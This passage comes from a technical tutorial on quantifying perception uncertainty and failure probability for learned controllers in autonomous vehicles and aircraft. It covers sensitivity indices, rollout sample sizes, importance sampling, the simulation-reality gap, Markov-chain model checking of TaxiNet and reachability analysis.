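An inaccurate surrogate gives inaccurate estimates of each input's share of the output variance. Iooss and Prieur (2017) tested this on a standard mathematical function in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. Their estimates were satisfactory when the surrogate explained 98% of the variance in the true output, but deteriorated quickly below that.

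### Sensor noise and a net for space debris

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Space Debris Capture with Active Tether-Net Systems* (Liu, Boonrath and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a learned controller. A simulated satellite throws a net at a spent rocket stage 11 m long and 3.9 m wide. Four small units with thrusters pull the net towards the target, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets their thrust from the target's observed position and motion.

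To measure the effect of sensor error, the researchers kept the rocket stage in one place and gave the policy false positions, wrong by up to 4.8 m in each direction. With three inputs and N = 500, this took 2,500 simulations of 6 to 15 minutes each, or 250 to 625 hours of computing.

| Error in the observed position | Capture quality: first-order | Capture quality: total | Fuel: first-order | Fuel: total |
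|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, first axis | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sideways, second axis | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Distance | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

The error sources rank in opposite order for fuel use and capture quality. Fuel use depends almost entirely on the error in distance, while capture quality depends mainly on the sideways errors, which can make the net miss. The first-order shares for capture quality add up to only 0.34, so most of its variance comes from combinations of errors. Improving only the distance sensor would make fuel use predictable but do little for capture quality.

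A share cannot exceed 1, so the value of 1.03 must include sampling error. The researchers also replaced negative estimates with zero. The estimates are probably precise enough to rank sideways errors above distance errors for capture quality, since the total shares differ by almost half the variance, but not to rank the two sideways axes against each other. The results also cover only one true position and one set of spin rates.

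The researchers also tried metrology's law of propagation, which needs only four simulations. One uses the average position, and each of the other three changes one coordinate slightly. For a net with fixed thrust, the resulting estimate of fuel variance was close to the one from 1,000 random simulations. The method failed for capture quality because occasional misses give that output a long tail, which can't be estimated from the slopes at the average position.

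### Correlated sources

The interpretation of Sobol indices depends on independent inputs. Iooss and Prieur show what goes wrong with the simplest possible case, Y = X₁, where a second input X₂ has no effect on Y but has a correlation of ρ with X₁. The shares are then

S₁ = 1, T₁ = 1 − ρ², S₂ = ρ², T₂ = 0.

Suppose a camera and a lidar sit on the same bent bracket, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the controller uses only the camera. Replacing the lidar would not affect the controller, but the lidar error still gets a first-order share of 64% because knowing it would reveal much about the camera error.

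Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide the output variance among the inputs in shares that don't overlap, are never negative and always add up to 1. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one increases the explained variance, and averages over every possible order. With two inputs, each input's Shapley effect is the average of its Sᵢ and Tᵢ. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), on the design of ground vehicles, uses Shapley effects as its main measure for dependent inputs.

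They divide the variance consistently, but they are not a shopping list. In the bracket example, the lidar still gets 32%. In the earlier lane case where the network partly compensates for the camera's tilt, with a correlation of −0.5, the shares are:

| Source | First-order share | Total share | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48% | 92% | 70% |
| Network | 8% | 52% | 30% |

The first-order shares add up to only 56% even though nothing interacts, so the shortfall from 100% no longer measures interaction. None of the columns can be used to predict what would happen if an engineer straightened the camera, either. The network would keep compensating for a tilt that was no longer there, and the error could grow.

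When the cause of a correlation is known, it is better to treat that cause as a separate input. The bent bracket then becomes one source and the remaining camera and lidar errors become two others, with all three independent. The ordinary indices then apply, and each share is attributed to something an engineer can repair.

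## Measuring the effect in closed loop by simulation

A calculation on recorded readings leaves out feedback, which can cancel an error before it matters or make it grow. To estimate the probability of failure over a mission, an engineer usually has to simulate many rollouts, with sensor and model errors drawn from the distributions described above.

### Feedback in the lane example

The lane controller shifts the car by u = −k(x + v), so the offset at the next image is

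xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ − kvₜ.

Suppose the controller is more forceful than before, with k = 0.5, and the error v has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Each error then moves the car by half the size of the error, so the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Without feedback, the shifts would add up over 100 images to a standard deviation of 1 m if the errors were independent, and 10 m if the error stayed constant.

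With feedback, the car also removes half of its existing offset at every image, so old errors fade. For independent errors, the standard deviation of the offset settles at

σₓ = σᵥ √(k / (2 − k)) = 0.115 m.

If consecutive errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of (1 + (1 − k)ρ) / (1 − (1 − k)ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the factor is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 0.187 m. A constant error pushes the car to x = −v, which gives 0.2 m.

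| Error from image to image | Offset with k = 0.2 | Offset with k = 0.5 | Chance of being more than 0.25 m to the right, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.067 m | 0.115 m | 1.5% |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.165 m | 0.187 m | 9% |
| Constant | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 11% |

A gentle controller averages over many images, which removes most of an independent error but none of a constant one. The last column gives the chance that the car overlaps the parked truck at a single moment. If the car takes ten images to pass the truck, the chance of an overlap during the pass is still 11% with a constant error. With independent errors, the car has ten partly separate chances to overlap the truck, so the total is between 1.5% and 15%. Simulating the whole pass would show where in that range it falls.

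Feedback can also make things worse. If the steering responds to each image three images late, any gain above 0.445 makes the car swing from side to side in ever wider arcs, however good the camera is. The controller with k = 0.5 would fail, while the one with k = 0.2 would not. Replaying recorded images would reveal nothing wrong with either controller.

Errors that depend on the car's position are also dangerous. Suppose the network follows the neighbouring lane's markings whenever the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its own lane. With the constant error above, the car gets that far from the centre in about 1 rollout in 80, and then leaves its lane. Recordings of a driver who stays close to the centre would not show this failure.

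### Open-loop predictions and scores

Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, had to correct for missing feedback on a full-size off-road vehicle. Their model predicts the vehicle's state five seconds ahead as a normal distribution. Leaving out the length of the time step, its covariance P changes as

Pₜ₊₁ = A Pₜ Aᵀ + Q,

where A contains the slopes of the next state with respect to the present one, and Q is the uncertainty that each step adds. Because the prediction assumes that nothing corrects the vehicle's course, its uncertainty became too large towards the end of the five seconds. A planner that relied on it would have avoided high speeds and narrow gaps that the vehicle could handle.

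The researchers therefore subtract a feedback term from A during operation. In the lane example, A is 1 without feedback and 0.5 with it, and Q is 0.01 m². After 50 images, the predicted standard deviation is 0.71 m without feedback and 0.115 m with it. But the lane controller has a known, fixed gain, whereas the off-road vehicle makes a new plan at every step. The researchers tuned their feedback gains by hand and call the correction a heuristic. Learning it properly would have required recordings of the vehicle following a fixed path in many conditions, which they did not collect.

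Too much predicted uncertainty slows the vehicle. On a 1.9 km stretch of trail, in one run with each setting, it averaged 9.5 m/s when the planner checked points two standard deviations from the predicted path and 10.75 m/s when it checked points one standard deviation away. Gibson and colleagues also found some faults, such as unstable behaviour at low speed, only by driving the vehicle, because these faults hardly affected the model's scores on recorded data.

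Open-loop scores for driving networks can also be poor predictors of closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results. For seven networks, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded reference path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, where −1 would be perfect agreement. NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores collisions, road-keeping and progress, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight networks. However, the network with the best collision and road-keeping scores came third in NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

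Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations grow over time. For example, a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. Their data are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it. The closed-loop score of a single network also varies by about 5 points between runs, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the ranking.

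In *DriveE2E* (2025), too, different networks performed best in open and closed loop, although the one with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed loop. Open-loop tests can therefore rule out poor controllers with little effort. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using at least one test of each kind.

### Setting up the rollouts

At the start of each rollout, the engineer samples the uncertain quantities that stay fixed throughout. At each step, the simulator generates a sensor reading, adds the time-varying errors, runs the controller and moves the vehicle. A perception error model can replace the rendered images to save time.

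| Quantity | When to draw it |
|---|---|
| Network weights, camera tilt, tyre grip, weather | Once per rollout |
| Pixel noise, isolated dropouts | At every reading |
| Drifting bias, wind, runs of missed detections | At every step, starting from the previous value |
| Starting noise of a policy that samples its actions | Once per action sequence |

In the lane example, the correlated error follows vₜ₊₁ = 0.9vₜ + 0.087nₜ, where nₜ is a new standard normal number at each step. This keeps the error's standard deviation at 0.2 m.

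The car on the road will have one known set of weights. Rollouts with that set already include the network's mistakes on simulated images, and they give the failure rate of that controller in that simulator. Rollouts with other plausible weights show how much the result depended on chance in training. They may also approximate mistakes that real images would cause and simulated ones do not. If the car averages the outputs of an ensemble while driving, every rollout should average the whole ensemble in the same way.

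A study should keep the results for each network separate. If four of five networks never fail and the fifth fails in 5% of rollouts, the average failure rate is 1%. More rollouts of these five cannot show whether networks like the one that fails make up 20% or 2% of those that training could produce.

To isolate the effect of sensor error, the engineer can run every scenario twice with the same random seed, once with the errors and once without. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses a similar design to test how driving networks perform in unfamiliar situations. It pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place with the same traffic, so other differences cannot explain a change in the score.

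Testing several error sizes is better than testing one, because performance can drop sharply between them. In *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024), a simulated robot with a learned planner reached its goal in 68% of runs with perfect distance readings. The success rate was still 68% when each reading had a random error of 30%, but fell to 33% at 40%. Tests at only 10% and 20% would not have revealed this drop. Without the tests at zero noise, the failures that occurred even with perfect readings might have been blamed on the sensor. The errors were independent for each beam, and an error common to all beams might do harm at a much lower level.

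### How many rollouts are needed

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is sufficient whatever the true probability. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of being further off, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

independent rollouts. At 95% confidence, 738 rollouts give the probability to within 0.05, and 18,445 give it to within 0.01. The steps within a rollout do not count separately, because they share the same weights, weather and biases.

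A margin of 0.01 is too wide for rare failures. To show that a failure rate is below p, the engineer can instead run a fixed number of rollouts and check that none fail. If the rate were p, the chance of n rollouts without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 rollouts without a failure, or about 47,000 if the plan allows one failure. The engineer has to choose the plan in advance, and start again with new random seeds after any repair to the controller.

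Running 30,000 ten-second rollouts would take 24 days at the speed of Joshi and colleagues' vehicle simulation. By the same reasoning, a rate of one in ten million hours, the figure in the EU regulation, requires about 30 million simulated hours.

### Bayesian controllers in CARLA

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues applied this approach to steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, 2019). They defined two measures. Probabilistic safety is the chance that the car stays within a safe region for a whole run. Real-time decision confidence is the chance that, for a single image, a network with randomly drawn weights would give nearly the same command as the one chosen. They estimated both by sampling and used the formula above to set the number of samples.

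They trained networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, all on drives at noon in clear weather. The car then had to enter a roundabout and take the first exit in various kinds of weather:

| Method | Probability of staying within the boundaries (± 0.05) |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

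Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. Its average over the dry conditions was 0.87, but rain brought it down to 0.58, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many rainy runs the test includes. The car drove less safely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful of the three approximations, than with variational inference. The researchers attributed this to the wide spread of its outputs, which took more of the car's paths over the boundary. Representing uncertainty faithfully is not enough to ensure safe driving, but the study used only one junction and one training run per method, so it cannot rank the three methods in general.

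The safety figures also leave out part of the model uncertainty. The car always took the most likely steering angle after combining the sampled weights, so the runs differed in the simulated world but not in the choice of network.

In a second test, a car trained with variational inference approached a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in unfamiliar conditions and never passed it safely. The researchers then made the car slow down and alert the operator when its decision confidence fell below 0.7, and brake and hand over control when it fell below 0.6. The car also slowed down when mutual information was high. With these changes, the probability of safety rose from 0.00 to 0.90. A car that always braked would have done at least as well, but this one also completed the familiar version of the test without requesting help from the operator. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how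 the uncertainty behaved in earlier, similar runs, so the result is weak evidence of how the thresholds would work elsewhere.

### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the lane error is constant during each rollout. The car crosses the right-hand line when v is below −0.85 m, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The engineer draws v from a normal distribution centred on −0.85 m instead of zero, and about half of the rollouts now end in a crossing. Each crossing counts not as 1 but as the weight

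w = p(v) / q(v),

where p is the true density and q the one used for sampling. At v = −0.85 m the weight is 0.00012. The average over all rollouts, with zero for those that stay in lane, is the estimated failure probability. About 480 rollouts give it to within 10%, compared with the 10 million or so that plain sampling needs.

Errors that change at every step are harder to handle, because each rollout's weight is the product of the weights at all its steps. If the engineer shifts each of 200 independent errors by 0.3 standard deviations, the rollout weights have an average of 1 and a variance of about 66 million, and a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

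*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduces this problem by letting the shift depend on the system's state. A neural network learns where an error would do harm and leaves the other steps almost unchanged. One test used a simulated F-16 fighter flying low with its nose down and its wings tilted. The controller had to level the wings and then pull up, while random errors affected the aircraft's measured orientation and rotation over 200 steps. The estimated probability of hitting the ground, from ten million plain simulations, was 6.6 in 100,000.

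With 50,000 simulations, the new method's estimate was off by 9% on average, compared with 74% for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 1.2 million simulations to be as accurate. The network had learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

A poorly chosen q can make the estimate less accurate than plain sampling, as happened with two older importance sampling methods on the F-16. In another test, a balanced pendulum could fall to either side, but one of these methods sampled only falls to one side and underestimated the failure probability by about 54%. The samples alone would not have revealed the missing falls. A small run of plain sampling at a milder failure limit is a useful check because it may find kinds of failure that the shifted samples miss.

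The tests also drew new errors at every step, so to include a constant bias, an engineer would have to add it to the starting state and shift its distribution too. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify the failure probability for a chosen set of starting states.

### Searching for the most likely failure

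An adaptive search uses the results of earlier simulations to decide what to try next. Adaptive stress testing, which often uses reinforcement learning, searches for the most likely sequence of errors that causes a failure. In the lane example with k = 0.5 and independent errors, the most likely sequence that makes the vehicle touch the truck ends with errors of −0.05, −0.09, −0.19 and −0.375 m. Each error is about twice the one before because the controller halves the effect of earlier errors at each step. Engineers can look for this pattern in recorded data. The search does not give the probability of failure, since many other sequences also end at the truck. Delecki and colleagues also note that such searches tend to converge on a single failure.

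A related method searches for the smallest sensor error that could cause a failure. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, did this for networks that choose from a short list of commands. From a given starting state, their algorithm checks every possible sequence of commands. Bayesian optimisation picks the starting states, using a statistical model of the results so far to predict where the required error is smallest.

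For a network that steers aircraft away from collisions, the smallest error was 0.63% of each sensor's range, or about 2.3° for an angle. The adaptive search came close to this after about 110 starting states, while random choice needed more than 200 on average. The adaptive search usually ended at 0.65% because the results change abruptly near the true minimum, while the statistical model represents them as varying smoothly.

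The study also covered a wingman aircraft rejoining its leader. In this task, it took deviations of 7.1% of the sensor range, or just under 100 feet, to cause a failure. The figure of under 1% in the paper's summary is for the collision-avoidance network. The researchers had simplified the rejoin controller so that it chose from a few fixed settings. When they fed the same errors to the original controller, which can give any command in a continuous range, the aircraft came close to each other but never collided.

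These percentages also don't measure how likely a failure is, because the algorithm picks the worst possible error at each step. In both aircraft tasks, most failures needed errors at more than three quarters of the steps, and no single wrong reading caused a failure in any of the four systems tested. Independent noise would rarely produce such a sequence of errors, but a persistent bias might, so an engineer whose search finds a small percentage should next run ordinary rollouts with a bias of that size.

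### Simulator and reality

All of these probabilities apply to the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead: it can give false confidence by missing failures that would occur on the road, or raise false alarms about failures that would not. The paper classifies 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Far more compared images, detections or paths, but even when these agree closely, the results of a safety test can still differ.

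A direct comparison comes from Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor readings. In the other, it received real readings with simulated objects added. One of the two controllers was a chain of modules using a depth sensor, and the other an end-to-end camera network. The table shows how many runs failed:

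| Test | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated readings | Real car, added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator gave false confidence in the first and third tests and a false alarm in the second. The end-to-end network had trained only on real images, which probably explains why it failed on simulated ones. The samples are small, and a split as uneven as the 4 to 0 in the first test would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

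A further experiment supports the first result. When the researchers gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation. The failures on the real track therefore came from perception errors that the simulator had left out, which an uncertainty analysis is supposed to include.

Vehicle models can be wrong too. For the same steering commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the model used only right turns. An engineer should correct a known error like this one, and sample parameters that remain uncertain, such as tyre grip, once per rollout.

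Adding simulated objects to real sensor readings reproduced the number of failures in all three tests. Every run requires a real vehicle and happens in real time, so this method can check a simulator but can't replace one when 30,000 rollouts are needed.

How realistic a simulator must be depends on what it is used to test. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered some simulators adequate for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception. One engineer noted that a network can behave differently after it is converted to run on the vehicle's computer. The rollouts should therefore use the converted network, with its real delay.

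Real runs are too few to confirm a low failure rate. Fifty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. But the same runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the car's offset to within about 10% and to show how long its errors persist. If the simulated offsets have the wrong spread or fade too quickly, the engineer can find the error missing from the simulator and add it before using the simulator to estimate how often rarer events occur.

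## Computing bounds on closed-loop failure

Rollouts estimate the probability of failure by counting failures across runs, so rare failures need many runs. Probabilistic model checking and reachability analysis use calculation instead. Model checking reduces the system to a small number of states and computes the probability of failure from the chances of moving between them. Reachability analysis assumes a limit on the perception error and computes every state the system could reach if the error stays within that limit. There are too many possible camera images to analyze them all, so both methods replace the camera and the network with a summary of their errors.

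### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how often the aircraft would fail by straying more than 8 m from the line or turning more than 35° away from it. They divided the permitted positions into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and the permitted headings into three bands of about 23°, which gives 15 states plus a failure state.

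They then ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often its estimate fell in each band. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, the network classifies a straight heading as left with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304. A second matrix gives the corresponding probabilities for position.

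The matrices turn the closed loop into a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading, looks up the controller's command and moves the aircraft. If P(s, s′) is the resulting probability of moving from state s to state s′, the probability of failing within n steps is

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) pₙ₋₁(s′),

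where p is always 1 in the failure state, and p₀ is 0 everywhere else. A program called a probabilistic model checker, here PRISM, carries out this calculation. For 30 steps, it took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, and the answer has no sampling error.

Engineers can also use the calculation to design a controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for controllers that meet a set requirement, given the measured perception errors. In one example, a robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision.

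### Two decisions by hand

The TaxiNet controller chooses its command from the estimated position and heading:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Go straight | Steer right | Steer left |
| Left of the line | Steer right | Steer right | Go straight |
| Right of the line | Steer left | Go straight | Steer left |

Take an aircraft that is on the line and heading straight. The network judges its position to be central with probability 0.842, left 0.010 and right 0.148. It judges its heading to be straight with probability 0.675, left 0.304 and right 0.021. The model treats the two estimates as independent, so the probabilities of the three commands are

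- straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.61
- right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.27
- left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.12

The last product in the first line comes from two errors that cancel. The network estimates that the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading left, so the controller makes no correction.

After a command to steer right, the modelled aircraft is in the next band to the right and heading right. A second command to steer right breaches the heading limit. This usually happens when the network classifies the aircraft as central (probability 0.339) and heading left (0.107), which have a combined probability of 0.036. A rarer combination, in which the network places the aircraft to the left of the line, raises the total to 0.037. The first command has probability 0.266, so the probability of a breach within two decisions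 is 0.266 × 0.037 = 0.0098, or about 1%. Two commands to steer left add only about 1 in 200,000, because the network classifies a left heading much more reliably than a right heading.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check. They used 5,554 other images to extract rules that link patterns of activity inside the network to errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If an image matches one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. The network chose the correct heading band in 76% of the accepted images, compared with 70% of all images. With the new matrices, the two-decision calculation gives 0.43%, less than half the earlier figure. Most of the reduction comes from the network mistaking a right heading for a left one less often.

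### What the chain leaves out

The calculation is exact for the Markov chain, but the chain can underestimate the aircraft's risk. In the model, an aircraft on the line whose heading is 11° off stays in the central band when the controller goes straight, although a real aircraft would drift 19 cm sideways for every metre it travelled. The model can also overestimate the risk, because it counts a second command to steer right as a breach whether the aircraft is heading 12° or 34° to the right.

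The chain also assumes that perception errors are independent from one step to the next. Under that assumption, the chance of ten rejected images in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but a smear on the lens could cause ten rejections in a row on every attempt. Păsăreanu and colleagues also state that they assume the test images are representative and conditions do not change.

The matrices also come from a finite number of images. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the chain gives this mistake a probability of zero, although the data are consistent with any rate up to about 0.18%. To account for such uncertainty, the researchers used FACT, a tool that computes a confidence interval for the failure probability. Within two hours, FACT could handle a setting of at most four steps, which allows only three movements in the published code. Even then, the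 researchers had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data, though this made little difference in the one shorter case they could check.

### Separate matrices for bright and dark scenes

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line, the network misclassified a straight heading as left in 44 bright images and 621 dark ones, and a right heading as left in 1 bright image and 23 dark ones.

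These kinds of mistake led to a breach in the calculation above. Both are much more common in the dark, so multiplying their average rates underestimates the risk. Suppose half of all taxi runs are bright and half are dark. The first mistake has a probability of 4% in bright light and 50% in the dark, and the second has a probability of 0.4% in bright light and 8% in the dark. Multiplying the averages gives 27% × 4.2% = 1.1%. But the light stays the same throughout a run, so the probability of making both mistakes is the average of 4% × 0.4% = 0.016% and 50% × 8% = 4%, which is 2.0%.

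Watson and colleagues built one Markov chain for each kind of lighting and ran them for two periods of 20 steps. The table gives the highest failure probability for any starting distribution in which the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of being on the line and heading straight:

| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
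| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark, then dark | 55% |
| One matrix from all images | 31% |

The single matrix overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high probabilities literally, because the chain still uses the same coarse states. The difference between bright and dark is more informative than either figure. A similar comparison for a simulated racing car gave a failure probability of 34% on four left turns and 7% on four right turns, so its designers would know to work on left turns first.

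To combine periods quickly, the researchers summarise each one by a matrix A, which contains the probabilities of moving between states without failing, and a vector b, which contains the probability of failing from each state. Two consecutive periods then have the summary

A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

Preparing the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, after which any sequence of lighting needed almost no further work.

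They also bound the risk when the order of bright and dark periods is not known in advance. They look for a condition on the aircraft's state distribution that limits the chance of failure in any period to ε and still holds at the end of the period if the aircraft has not failed. The chance of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With only bright periods and ε = 1%, the bound after ten periods is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they use ε = 30.6%, and the bound reaches 84% after five periods, which is too high to be useful.

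### Intervals in place of single probabilities

A more general way to allow for limited data is to replace each probability with an interval and use the worst value in that interval at every step. In the two-decision example, using a 95% interval for each entry raises the breach probability from 0.98% to at most about 1.3%. The intervals would have to be somewhat wider for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence.

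*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) constructs such intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of images. Scarbro and Mangal describe related work by Cleaveland and co-workers that uses intervals for model checking before deployment. Cleaveland and co-workers also widen the intervals to allow for differences within each state, which addresses part of the problem of coarse states.

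During operation, Scarbro and Mangal's software blocks a command unless its probability of being safe is high enough for every error rate within the intervals. With a 95% threshold per decision, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 TaxiNet decisions is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. Of 200 simulated runs, 66% avoided failure, although in many of those the software eventually blocked every command. The guarantee is much lower than the observed rate because it assumes the worst permitted case at every decision.

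The intervals also cover only the error from having a limited number of images. With about 2,000 images of right-heading aircraft, the interval for mistaking that heading for left extends about 1.4 percentage points to each side, but going from bright to dark images lowered heading accuracy by 37 points. An engineer should therefore group the images by condition and calculate intervals for each group. If the light can change during a run, the state can include it, which would double the number of TaxiNet states from 15 to 30.

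### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis avoids both the coarse states and the assumption of independent errors. It starts with the set of possible initial states, applies every permitted perception error, and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step. It then repeats this from each new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system cannot fail during the steps covered while its perception errors stay within the limit.

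In the lane example, suppose the car starts within 0.1 m of the centre and the error never exceeds 0.4 m. With k = 0.2, the largest possible offset r changes as

rₜ₊₁ = 0.8rₜ + 0.2 × 0.4.

It reaches 0.37 m after ten images and never exceeds 0.4 m. If the error is constant with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, it stays within 0.4 m in about 95% of runs. The car has 0.85 m to spare on the open road, so the analysis bounds the chance of crossing a line at about 5%. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000, counting both lines. Beside the parked truck, the car has only 0.25 m to spare, and the analysis is inconclusive because the set contains a state in which the car touches the truck but doesn't include that state's probability.

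For real systems, the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Much of it comes from losing track of how quantities depend on each other. The lane controller subtracts a fifth of the estimated offset, so a car far to the right gets a large correction to the left. A calculation that stores only the range of the offset and the range of the correction has to allow for a car far to the right that steers further right. The formula then becomes

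rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + 0.2(rₜ + 0.4),

and after ten images the computed offset is 2.7 m instead of 0.37 m.

Better tools describe each state as a polynomial in the initial values plus a small interval for the remaining error, which preserves much of this dependence. But a set of states can also lie across a threshold in the controller, so that some lead to a left turn and others to a right turn. The tool must then follow each branch separately, and the number of branches can double at every such step.

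### Error bounds that depend on the state

The limit on the perception error has to come from data, and Geng and colleagues compute it with the conformal rule. They divide the state space into regions and set a separate limit for each, because a car's perception may be poor near a corner but good on a straight. For each region, the rule uses the largest error that occurred there during each run. The researchers divide the tolerated 5% among the regions so that all the limits hold together in at least 95% of runs. They choose the regions with an automated search on separate data, to keep the reachable sets small.

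If the limits hold for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%, the system stays inside the reachable sets with at least that probability. This requires that new runs resemble the calibration runs, including in their starting positions, and that the model of how the vehicle moves is accurate.

The first test used Mountain Car, in which a simulated car with a weak engine must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. A network trained only on sharp images estimated the car's position from blurred ones. The second test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 lidar distances. Each test had 4,000 runs, half of them reserved for checking the limits. The comparison method sets limits by time step instead of by region.

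| System and type of limit | Total size of the sets | Test runs within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Mountain Car, 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

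For Mountain Car, using seven regions made the sets 21% smaller than with time-based limits but took five times as long. With two regions, the sets were much larger than with time-based limits. For the racing car, the sizes hardly differed. The nine-region sets stayed 21.0 cm from the nearest wall, about 1 cm further than the time-based ones. The paper calls the improvement significant in both tests, a description that fits Mountain Car better than the racing car.

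The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the computation produces many branches. To limit them, Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into one larger set. With at most 25 branches at each step, computing five seconds of driving took 49 hours, and the sets came within 9 cm of the wall. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and the distance to 21 cm. Raising it to 500 increased the time to 336 hours but did not improve the distance.

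The racing car has at most a 5% chance of coming within 21 cm of a wall. Lowering this bound to 1 in 10,000 would mean dividing that small probability among nine regions. With equal shares, the conformal rule would need about 90,000 calibration runs. Observing no crash in 30,000 rollouts would support the same crash rate with 95% confidence, so counting crashes needs fewer runs if the goal is only to estimate a failure rate. Reachability analysis adds a guarantee for every starting position in the initial set and every sequence of errors within the limits, including sequences that no simulated run contained.

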